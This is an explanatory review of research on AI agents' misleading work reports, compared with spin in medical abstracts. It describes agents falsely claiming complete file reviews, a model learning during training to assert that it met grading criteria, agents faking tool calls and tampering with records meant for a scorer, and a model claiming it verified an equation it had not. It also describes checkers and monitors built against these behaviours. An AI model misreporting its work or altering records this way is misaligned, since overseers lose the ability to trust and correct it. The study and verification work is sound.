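In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a display that shows an AI agent's work as a diagram of connected steps. Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed recorded runs of office tasks, such as screening three CVs for a job. In some sessions they had only an ordinary chat display, with progress updates, the agent's reply and the files it had produced, and in others they also had the diagram. They judged the work correctly in 7 of 23 chat-only sessions (30%) and in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%).

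Screen recordings showed how participants reached their judgements. Those who looked only at the finished output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the original request, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who missed an error had seen three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed nothing was wrong. The participant compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have both compared sources and judged better for other reasons.

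The totals only partly measure how well participants caught an agent's mistakes, because in two of the four tasks the error was in the user's instructions, which the agent had followed. When the agent was at fault, participants were right in 2 of 11 chat sessions and 5 of 12 sessions with the diagram.

Every run also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The diagram may have helped people find errors, or it may only have made them more suspicious. The same doubt applies to the experienced researchers in Shinohara's trial, who gave low ratings to sound conclusions as well as overstated ones.

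### AI models reading spun abstracts

Yun and colleagues repeated SPIIN with 22 AI models in place of clinicians, using the same 30 pairs of cancer abstracts and the same five questions. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

The team first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The models averaged 67%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. Some of the weakest gave the same answer for nearly every abstract.

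In a separate test, the models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for SPIIN's human readers. All 22 models' ratings rose more than the humans' did, including those of the six models that were best at detecting spin.

The size of the shift needs careful interpretation because the two versions of an abstract often give different figures. In one pair, about a test for precancerous changes of the cervix, the passages that Yun and colleagues quote from the spun version report a higher detection rate in a subgroup of women (14.4% against 11.4%). The neutral version gives the overall result, which was not significant (21.8% against 19.9%). GPT-4o Mini rated the spun version 7 and the neutral one 3. Someone who sees only the favourable subgroup has some reason to expect more from the test, so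 part of the shift was a response to selected evidence. However, the clinicians saw the same selected evidence, and their ratings shifted far less.

The models also reproduced spin when they simplified abstracts. Yun and colleagues had them explain each abstract in language a fifth-grader could follow, then asked three of the models to rate the treatments from these explanations alone. The three models rated the treatments' benefits 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the explanations came from spun abstracts. The experiment shows that spin remained in the explanations, but not how much it would mislead a patient, because no people read the explanations and the three models were easily swayed.

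### Why detecting spin was not enough

A model detects spin by recognising a pattern, and the detection prompt helped by defining spin and giving examples. To avoid being swayed by spin, the model has to work out what it would have concluded from a fair account, but the abstract may omit the figures needed for that. The rating prompt also didn't mention spin, so a model that could have spotted it wasn't told to look for it.

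Yun and colleagues tried several prompts that mentioned spin. They also ran the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using neutral versions that GPT-4o wrote.

| What the prompt added | Shift, cancer abstracts | Shift, other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| The model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| The correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
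| A request to detect spin and then rate, in one answer | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than for cancer |

Telling the models the correct verdict removed less than half of the effect in both sets, but it should have removed most of it if they had merely failed to check for spin. Asking for both steps in one answer worked best on the cancer abstracts and brought the average shift close to that of human readers.

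The lower ratings may not mean that the models assessed the evidence better. Researchers prompted the models to treat abstracts with spin more sceptically, which a model could do by taking a few points off any abstract labelled as spun. With the combined prompt, GPT-4o Mini lowered its rating of the spun cervical abstract from 7 to 4 and of the neutral one from 3 to 2. Researchers could test this explanation by falsely labelling neutral abstracts as spun. If the ratings fell just as far, the models would be reacting to the label.

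Tests on newer models are scarce. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) used only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested one part of spin detection, deciding whether a trial's planned and reported outcomes were the same. A vote among three models was right for 90% of the pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for nearly 79%. The study did not measure whether spin changed the models' judgement of a treatment. Today's leading models are far more capable than any that Yun and colleagues tested and may well be harder to sway, but this still needs to be measured.

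### Finding spin through a model's mistakes

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used an easily misled model to look for spin indirectly. They asked it whether a trial had met its primary outcome, once giving it only the abstract's conclusion and once giving it the title and whole abstract. If the model answers yes from the conclusion but no from the whole abstract, the conclusion may be misleading.

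The team applied this to 250 cancer trials from seven major journals, each with two groups and one primary outcome. Two of the researchers had established that 104 of the trials did not meet their primary outcome. OpenAI's o1, the best of three models, was right for 92% of the 250 trials when given only the conclusion and 97% when given the full abstract.

o1 rated ten of the unsuccessful trials as successful from the conclusion alone but not from the whole abstract. Six of these conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms. They clearly named the better treatment, which was the established one, but o1 had assumed that the better treatment must be the new one.

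Eight useful warnings out of ten is a good rate for an editor who can check each one in a minute, but the method probably misses a lot. It flagged about 10% of the unsuccessful trials, while human raters in the studies of heart trials found spin in 24% to 48% of such conclusions. It can catch a conclusion only if the wording makes an unsuccessful trial look successful, so it misses milder exaggeration. Koechli and colleagues also read ten randomly chosen abstracts that the method had not flagged, and one of them reported the primary outcome only for a favourable subgroup.

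### AI models judging agents' work

An AI judge may receive only the request and the agent's final reply, which is all a busy user would read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk to find out what such a judge can detect. The test had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, made by taking correct runs and adding one fault to each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same. For instance, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

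A judge that read only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. This looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the original correct runs just as often, since their replies were identical. Mohammadi therefore measures detection as a difference:

detection = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The model scored zero on the hidden faults. It was a fairly small model from 2024, but a stronger one would also score zero, because the text it received contained no trace of the fault. Smyth and colleagues make the same point about overclaims when they argue that a convincing final reply cannot establish that the work took place.

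When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was still bad at checking the reply, and caught only nine of the 50 runs in which the planted fault was an invented promise to the customer. Having the record did not lead the model to compare the agent's statements with it.

Records can mislead a judge too, since they include the agent's own commentary. *OSReward* (2026), which tests AI judges on computer tasks, describes a failed run that several judges accepted because its record read like that of a completed task. In another case, the agent's narration outweighed the evidence on the screen, where a required command never appeared.

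This credulity matters most when a judge's scores train a model. According to *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model increasingly claimed during training that its answers met the grading criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. The judge could still give these answers high scores. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a simulator learned to insert assurances of success that raised judges' scores without making it more accurate. These two cases don't show how often training goes wrong this way, but they are direct examples of the incentive that researchers suspect drives overclaiming.

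### Agents that rely on a subagent's summary

An agent that delegates reading to a subagent is also judging work from a summary. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied work reports, tested what happens when that summary is wrong. Fourteen models each summarised three documents using a subagent that returned five sentences per document. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of the subagent's summaries with a false one. In the summary of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, they replaced attention with convolution, an older technique.

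The agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average, ranging from 22.5% to 61.4% across models. Even when a model had stated the claim correctly without help, it repeated the false version 26.8% of the time. In a harder test, where agents used a subagent's report to answer questions about long documents, 94.7% of answers contained the false claim.

The agents could not easily check the summary, because the subagent did not return the source text and gave the same summary when asked again. They could still have relied on their own knowledge or warned the user. The 40.1% may also make them look more skeptical than they were. Even with accurate summaries, the six models in a follow-up test gave the main claim correctly only 68% of the time, so the agents probably left out some false claims simply because they were shortening the text, not because they doubted them.

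Yang, Song and colleagues counted warnings to users only for two other tools, web search and code execution. When an agent adopted a false result from either tool, it warned the user in 4.2% of its answers. One model accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

When one of the Qwen models accepted a false result from running code, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time, but it still gave the user the false result. So models tested in 2026 on a different task could also detect a fault without resisting it. In a smaller test with web search, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted false results about half the time.

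Instructions helped only a little with the subagent's summaries.

| Instruction to the agent | False claims repeated | Correct when the summary was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 68.1% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 29.3% | 63.7% |
| Verify conflicts by using tools again | 35.2% | 69.9% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 38.0% | 66.4% |

The most effective instruction also made the agents less accurate when the summary was right, so part of its benefit came from making them distrust summaries in general. Asking for disclosure, which takes the agent almost no effort, barely changed what the agent passed on.

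### Which findings on clinicians recur

| Finding in readers of abstracts | People overseeing agents | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Many don't check beyond the short version | Recurs | Depends on what developers supply |
| Access to the full version does not ensure better judgement | Recurs | Mixed: step-by-step checks found hidden faults but missed most invented promises |
| Spin makes readers more favourable | Not tested | Recurs, and more strongly, in models from 2024 or earlier |
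| Readers can sense a problem and still be swayed | Individual cases | Recurs, including in 2026 |
| Added warnings change little | Not tested | Prompts and labels helped in part |
| Omission may mislead more than wording | Not tested | Not tested |

People judging AI work most resemble doctors reading abstracts in how little they check. In 13 of the 23 chat sessions that Wu and colleagues recorded, participants either looked only at the output or made no visible check, and they were right in one of those sessions. The doctors in the Dutch hospital read no further than the abstract more than half the time they opened one. Access to more detail did not reliably help either group. Participants in the Microsoft studies always had the full list of steps, but in the last study they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Similarly, the residents with access to full papers did not clearly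 outperform those with abstracts.

Evidence that people can notice a fault and still be misled by it is weaker for both groups. SPIIN's results weakly suggest it, but only in group averages, and the results of Shinohara's trial suggest the opposite. The pattern is much clearer in AI models, partly because researchers can ask the same model whether it notices the fault and how it judges the work, or read its reasoning.

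The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have run a trial like SPIIN on work reports to measure how much an overclaim changes a person's decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed how people saw an agent's work, but neither team compared an honest report with a misleading one about the same work. Researchers could do this with an incomplete file review from OverclaimBench. They could write one report that admits some files were unread and another that claims to cover everything, then show each report to a randomly chosen half of a group of developers. The difference in how often the two halves accept the review would show the effect of the overclaim.

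## Estimating the risk of overseeing AI through summaries

Nobody has measured how many faults overseers miss by trusting agents' reports, so an estimate has to combine measurements with assumptions. OverclaimBench is the best starting point, because Smyth and colleagues planted the defects themselves and could count how many each review missed. An estimate based on it applies only to long file reviews.

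### Defects behind a misleading report

In OverclaimBench, 622 of the 1,140 runs (54.6%) ended in a misleading report. The planted defects are a better guide to what an overseer loses. Checking every run for each defect in its folder gives 3,420 checks.

| Outcome for the planted defect | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported it | 1,718 | 50% |
| Agent missed it and gave a misleading report | 993 | 29% |
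| Agent missed it but admitted a gap | 367 | 11% |
| Agent missed it despite touching every file | 342 | 10% |

The estimate concerns the 29% of cases in which the defect is still in the folder and the report gives the overseer no reason to look for it. The overseer at least had a warning when the agent admitted a gap. Searching the record for unopened files would find nothing in cases where the agent opened every file.

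Let s be the share of reports that overseers accept without opening the record, and d the chance that opening it reveals the gap. A defect stays hidden if the overseer never opens the record, or opens it and fails to notice the gap:

undetected loss = 0.29 × (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

Suppose that overseers accept 80% of reports without opening the records, and notice 90% of the gaps in the records they do open. They would then trust misleading reports that hide 0.29 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 24%, of all the planted defects. Checking one record in five would reduce this loss by only five percentage points, from 29%.

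The formula simplifies to 0.29 × (1 − (1 − s)d), so the result depends on (1 − s)d, the share of records opened multiplied by the share of gaps noticed.

| Records opened | 40% of gaps noticed | 65% noticed | 90% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 23% | 20% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| 100% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

From a starting loss of 24%, opening 30% of records instead of 20% would lower the loss by 2.6 percentage points. That is about four and a half times the 0.6-point reduction from noticing every gap instead of 90% of them. But if overseers already open 80% of records and notice only 40% of gaps, noticing ten percentage points more gaps would lower the loss twice as much as opening ten percentage points more records. Better displays of the record would mainly help people who already look at it.

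### How realistic the assumptions are

One survey loosely supports the value of 0.8 for s. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions. But this is a share of developers, not of reports, and developers who keep logs may seldom read them. Developers can also catch a bad edit without the record by inspecting the lines of code the agent changed, as 56% of those surveyed did. This doesn't help with a file review, where the agent changes no code.

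In the second Microsoft study, participants had the agent's full list of steps on the screen next to a shorter display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that participants referred to the full list 14 times, in a study with 105 judgements. The shorter displays also had screenshots, so participants were not relying only on the agent's own account.

A d of 0.9 is probably too optimistic for people. Participants in that study recognized only 39% to 65% of the wrong answers as wrong, depending on the display. Using those rates for d would raise the loss to between 25% and 27%. The study was small, and spotting a wrong answer is a different task from spotting unread files, so the figures are only a rough guide.

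The formula also assumes that overseers are equally likely to open the record whether or not the report is misleading, which may not be true. A confident claim of a complete review gives them little reason to check, which would make the loss larger. But the clinicians in SPIIN were more interested in reading the full paper after a spun abstract than after a neutral one. If overseers react similarly, the loss would be smaller.

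An overseer who notices a gap may also still miss the defect. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. At that rate, complete reviews would have missed about 612 of the 1,887 defects at stake in the misleading runs. The agents actually missed 993. An overseer who noticed every gap and had each review finished would therefore recover about 380 defects, or 11% of all those planted. This figure is rough, because agents finished some tasks more often than others and the defects were not equally hard to find. Still, the harm that honest reports would prevent is probably less than half as large as the 24%, which measures defects behind a trusted misleading report.

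Among models that attempted all five tasks, the share of runs that ended in a misleading report also varied by model, from 36% for Claude Opus 5 to 75% for GPT-5.6-luna.

### What a claim of completeness proves

Agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 runs in which they had left files untouched. They touched every file in another 366 runs, but Smyth and colleagues did not count how many of the reports from those runs claimed a complete review. Even if all of them did, 366 of the 775 claims (47%) would be true. If half did, the share would be 31%.

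These figures use the benchmark's generous standard for counting a file as touched. Agents read every distinctive line in only 19.3% of runs, or about 220, so if a complete review means reading everything, at most about 35% of the claims could be true.

Before seeing the report, an overseer who knew only the benchmark's averages would give a run a 32% chance of having touched every file. A claim of completeness raises that chance to at most 47%. For some models, the claim is even weaker evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro never touched every file in its 40 runs, so all 22 of its claims to have done so were false. Up to 18 of Grok-4.6's 26 claims could be true, but only because when it missed files, it usually left that out of its report instead of claiming to have touched them all.

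The value of the claim depends heavily on how often agents finish. Suppose that an agent finished 90% of its tasks and falsely claimed completion in 53% of the rest, the same rate as in OverclaimBench. The share of true claims would be:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.53) = 0.94

An overseer could reasonably rely on such claims for routine work, but the same reporting habit makes them nearly useless on a long review, which is the kind of work an overseer would least like to repeat.

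### Ordinary coding reports

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of ordinary coding reports, and 55% of OverclaimBench runs ended in a misleading report. These rates are not interchangeable, because the 37% figure covers many faults besides unread files and comes from tasks that were not chosen to be long and tedious.

The 37% also cannot replace the 29% in the formula, because it is a share of reports and the formula needs a share of defects. Nobody planted defects in the ordinary sessions, so the number of serious faults that the unfaithful claims concealed is unknown. Ordinary coding also exposes some errors by itself, as with the missing database tables, whereas a security hole that a file review overlooked causes no error message.

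False claims in the ordinary sessions were clustered in some of the reports. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic checker on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, roughly 70% of reports would contain an unfaithful one if such claims were scattered at random, but only 37% did. An overseer who finds one false claim therefore has good reason to check the others in the same report.

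Developers' accounts suggest that the problem is common outside benchmarks. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This figure reflects only the cases developers noticed, and it can't be used to calculate what share of agents' reports are wrong.

### What the medical evidence adds

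Medicine has better evidence on reading habits than AI research does. In the Dutch hospital log, doctors stopped at the abstract in at least 54% of the searches in which they opened one. If overseers opened records as often as those doctors opened papers, and still noticed 90% of gaps, the undetected loss would be at least 17%, which is well below 24% but still about one defect in six.

Of the 622 misleading reports, 213 were omissions. The trials with readers tentatively suggest that omission misleads them more than wording does, which is a reason to include these reports in the estimate. If overseers never took silence to mean that the agent had read everything, one could exclude these reports, and the estimate would fall from 24% to 17%.

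Overseers may also find it hard to recognise a harmful omission, because agents' reports routinely leave out so much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only about 5% of the claims in coding agents' reports concerned something the agent had not done. They also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action in each agent's log from its report. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores were no better when the agent had kept to its plan, so a report that leaves out a lot does not indicate that the agent departed from its plan.

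The medical trials cannot provide a value for s. SPIIN found that spin raised readers' ratings by 0.71 points out of 10, but the formula uses the probability that someone accepts a piece of work. To convert one to the other, we would need to know what rating leads an overseer to accept the work, and nobody has measured that. Shinohara's trial found no such increase, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for some kinds of overstatement.

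Rates of spin cannot replace the measurements of agents' reports either, because most of these rates come from trials with non-significant primary outcomes. Medical researchers have much less evidence on spin in trials that succeeded.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with medicine fits best when an overseer judges the work alone and has only the report to read. As with abstracts, whoever did the work also wrote the summary, and a favourable summary may be rewarded more than an accurate one. Smyth and colleagues cite two studies relevant to this incentive. In one, people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In the other, training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

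Overseers also have their own reasons not to open the longer document. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers who found it hard to review agents' code because they had not written it. Some felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Developers may be under even more pressure than clinicians to rely on summaries, because clinicians rarely have to read several new versions of the same paper in one day.

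Errors can also pass from one summary to the next in both settings. Press releases mostly repeated the spin already in the abstract. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference from medicine is that software can search an agent's record. Smyth and colleagues needed no human or AI judgement to work out which files each agent had touched. An overseer could run the same check on every review, which would make s close to zero for unread files. Medicine has no equivalent, because whoever writes the abstract also writes the full text, often with the same spin.

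It is harder to check automatically whether a repair works than whether an agent opened a file. The checker that Yang and colleagues built caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in ordinary coding reports, while the same underlying model caught 60% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. If an overseer ran the better checker on every OverclaimBench record and it performed equally well there, it would miss about 94 of the 720 defects hidden by explicit overclaims. It might also miss all 273 hidden by omissions, since those reports contain no false claim of completeness. The undetected loss would then be about 11%, so the overseer would also need a simple list of unopened files.

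AI judges can also be too generous. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's comparison on 99 claims, an AI judge marked 67% as supported by the log, while a human coder marked 36%. Most of the disagreements favoured the agent. The judge used a smaller and older model than Yang and colleagues' checker. The record itself may also be incomplete, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

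An overseer can also often rerun the work. Repeating a file review takes only computing time, not the years and new patients that a clinical trial needs. Most of an agent's actions can also be undone. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. However, that pattern might miss a payment or an email to a customer.

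A second run may also miss the same defects as the first, because the same model may skip the same kinds of file each time. If two reviews each missed half of the defects at random, together they would miss a quarter, but two runs of the same model could miss more. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, for example, would have been a poor way to get a complete review. A different model would probably be better for the second review, though the two might still miss some of the same defects.

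Journals have had little success in changing authors' habits by sending them instructions. Developers can retrain a model, but the evidence so far that this solves the problem is discouraging. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Among the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have helped. It may have worked on plainly impossible tasks but not carried over to tasks that were merely long. Smyth and colleagues also cite a case in which standard safety training removed bad behaviour from chat-like tests but not from agent tasks.

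A researcher who habitually spins results affects a few dozen papers, but a popular model writes reports for a vast number of users. If its developer releases a version that hides gaps more often, all of those users receive worse reports at about the same time, and few of them see enough reports to notice. Scale also makes the risk easier to manage, because a few hundred test runs can reveal the habit for every user. Medical researchers have to sample hundreds of abstracts by different authors to estimate a rate of spin, and a clinician can infer little about the next author from that rate. A measurement of one model is a better guide to its next report, provided that the task is similar and the developer hasn't updated the model since.

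## Requirements and checks that could make AI work reports more accurate

The easiest way to get a more accurate work report is to ask the agent for one, but this relies entirely on the agent's answer. Other measures rely less on what the agent says, because software or a second model checks the record of its work, the files it left behind, or the results of running the code again. Developers can also try to train agents to report their work more accurately.

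### Asking for a fuller account

The prompts in OverclaimBench already asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, but some detailed answers were wrong. After reviewing a company's infrastructure code, Claude Fable 5 reported a "full read" of about 100 files and named the areas it had covered. It had not opened 22 of the files, including the one with the only planted defect, a disabled response to a fraud alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs against some meeting minutes, but it had opened only 21 of the proofs.

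Despite the request, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. This resembles the medical trials in which instructions to authors did not clearly improve abstracts, while enforced checklists made them more complete. But every agent in OverclaimBench received the request, so the benchmark can't show whether it helped. Without it, even more agents might have left the gap out of their reports.

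The request was also loose. An agent can describe its scope without mentioning unread files. If asked to list every file it did not open, it would find it harder to be vague. It could still give a false list, but software could check the list against the record in seconds.

Some agents gave a useful account anyway. In one review of the payments service, Claude Opus 5 explained that it had chosen about 100 files by risk and read them in full, and had only searched the other 120 or so for particular problems. The 54 files it left unopened were all in the groups it described as searched.

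### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of completion state what the task required, which version the agent tested and under what conditions, and what remains unverified, with the supporting evidence attached. This is stricter than existing guidance, which they note already asks agents to give the commands they ran and the results. In their cases, the agent had usually taken a real action but claimed too broad an outcome for it.

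In one of their cases, an agent ran an error-checking tool on some code and kept only the line of output showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent announced "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Putting that line next to the claim would have shown readers that the tool had finished, but not whether it had found errors.

For the missing database tables, a report in this form might look like the following. The compilation test is invented.

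| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required | The tables exist before other parts of the program use them |
| Changed | Start-up now calls the routine that creates the tables (edited lines attached) |
| Tested | The program compiles (full output attached) |
| Not verified | Whether the routine creates the tables, and whether the errors stop after a restart |
| Status | Edit made, repair unconfirmed |
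| Next check | Restart the server and list its tables |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how such reports affect the decisions of the people who receive them. The study by Xu and colleagues offers some indirect support, since evidence from the record improved an AI reader's answers and bare mentions did not. But the redesigned display with green ticks may have made people more confident in wrong answers, and a tidy table could do the same. The agent also chooses what to attach, so the agent that filtered the tool's output would have attached the filtered version. Software that attached the full output automatically would avoid this.

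A trial with readers would need far more people than the 12 to 20 in the existing oversight experiments. Suppose that half of developers accept a misleading report in the usual form, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. The number of people in each group is about:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group if each person judges one report. The researchers would also need to include reports on sound work, because a format that leads people to reject everything is no improvement.

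### Comparing each claim with the record

FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built, takes a complete report and the record that preceded it. It picks out the claims that the record could confirm or contradict and searches the record for evidence on each. It then returns a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It checks for the types of error that the team had found in disputed reports, such as a test result that doesn't belong to the version named in the report.

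FaithDetector runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model working from the same documents but with only a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims. They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

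For unfaithful claims, FaithDetector had a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.870, for an F1 of 0.889. Its F1 for faithful claims was 0.972. Its macro-F1, the simple average of the two F1 scores, was 93.06%. This average gives the rarer unfaithful claims the same weight as the faithful ones. The plain request had a macro-F1 of 80.42%, about 13 points lower (confidence interval 9.7 to 15.5).

Approximate counts, worked out from the published rates, give a better idea of what a user would notice.

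| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 420 | 288 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the page had a button for loading more items. FaithDetector caught this and the plain request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, even though installation normally creates it.

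The test has several limits. Yang and colleagues wrote both the detector and the answer key, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. They left out claims that the annotators could not settle, which may be the ones where a user most needs help. The comparison can't show whether the error categories made the difference or whether any instruction to check a report claim by claim would have worked as well. The test covered only published sessions, and the detector can't flag a gap that a report never mentions.

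### Helping people trace a claim

Other tools make the evidence easier to find and leave the verdict to a person. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that runs alongside an agent and turns its log into a graph. Each command and its result form one unit, and a second AI model groups these units into phases such as inspecting, editing and testing. The same model adds labelled links, such as one showing that a test checked a change or that a table supports a conclusion. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original log.

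In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and reported one passing test run. The graph showed two, one that tested the function's main behaviour and a later one that tested a repair for missing points on the route. A reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the claim.

Kim and colleagues did not measure how accurate the graphs are or test them with reviewers. They warn that the links can be incomplete or wrong because a model infers them, so they keep the log visible. An overseer also has to open a graph to benefit from it.

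All these methods need a record that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read their records and tried tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a log, but the log may still lack the evidence needed to check a claim. In *ClaimReceipt* (2026), neither transcripts nor ordinary signed receipts settled any of 12 claims, while receipts designed for those claims settled all 12. The perfect score mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since its developers had specified in advance what evidence each claim required.

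### Checking the result as well

A record of an agent's actions does not always show their results. The agent that tried to repair the database did add the calls, but the tables did not exist. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker the team built, called Sauron, that also inspects the files and data an agent leaves behind.

Sauron works from a list of requirements for the task. One model looks up evidence and proposes claims about it. Ordinary software checks exact claims, such as a stored value, against the source. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation. It sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. A requirement counts as met only if verified claims support it.

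In one example, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that the report was updated. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A reader would notice the discrepancy only by comparing the two figures.

Sanayei and colleagues tested several judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 637 pairs of runs. Each pair consisted of a run with a planted fault and a clean version of that run.

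| Judge | What it could inspect | Faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's reply | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with the record | Reply and record | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron | Reply, record and final files | 97% | 2% |

The judge that saw only the reply flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Giving the judge the record as well helped a lot, except when the agent's claims conflicted with the final files. In tests of that type of fault, the judge with the record flagged almost every clean run and almost none of the faulty ones.

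The 97% figure is for planted faults, and Sauron did less well on real errors. On TRAIL, a public collection of recorded agent runs without the final files, it identified both the location and the type of 44% of errors in one set of tasks and 10% in a set of programming tasks. Many of those errors didn't involve false reports, so these figures don't directly measure how well it checks claims. Sauron also needs a list of requirements, which averaged 26 per task in the main test, and few users would write one. That test cost about $3 per task, compared with 76 cents for the judge that read only the reply.

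Most of the benefit seems to come from looking at the record. Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 when Sanayei and colleagues removed the record, but by only 0.03 when they turned off the separate checking of claims, which also cut the cost by 40%.

A checker can rerun the work instead of relying on the log. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that does this for research papers written by AI agents. For each claim about an experiment, the system plans what to run, what result to expect and when to stop, then revises the plan if the evidence is insufficient.

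Rerunning code can still reproduce a false result. OpenAI gives an example in its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports its tests of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. The script assigned the known answer, so rerunning it would have given the correct number, and someone had to read the code to see that the number had not been computed.

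### Training agents to admit gaps

Training could reduce the need for these checks. But after OpenAI began rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks, its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The table breaks that figure down by type of report.

| Share of incomplete runs | GPT-5.6 models | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | 48% | 55% |
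| Gap not mentioned | 45% | 21% |

All three GPT-5.6 models left gaps unmentioned more often than the other models did on average, though they did not stand out for false claims. A reward for admitting failure should have discouraged these omissions if its effect had carried over to long file reviews.

These results show that training did not make the GPT-5.6 models reliably disclose unread files, but without a comparison model, the results can't show whether the rewards helped. Smyth and colleagues establish that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after introducing the method, but not how much these models were trained with it. Training on impossible tasks may prepare agents poorly for long ones, because a missing tool stops the agent and gives it something obvious to report, while nothing stops an agent that has read too few files.

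The problem appears to persist even when a task is blocked. In tests with unavailable tools and impossible coding tasks, a monitor that read only GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning missed some dishonest behaviour. OpenAI examined these cases and found that the reasoning often included a plan to disclose the failure or described it as temporary, but the final answer could still present unverified work as done. The card does not use these cases to estimate how often this happens.

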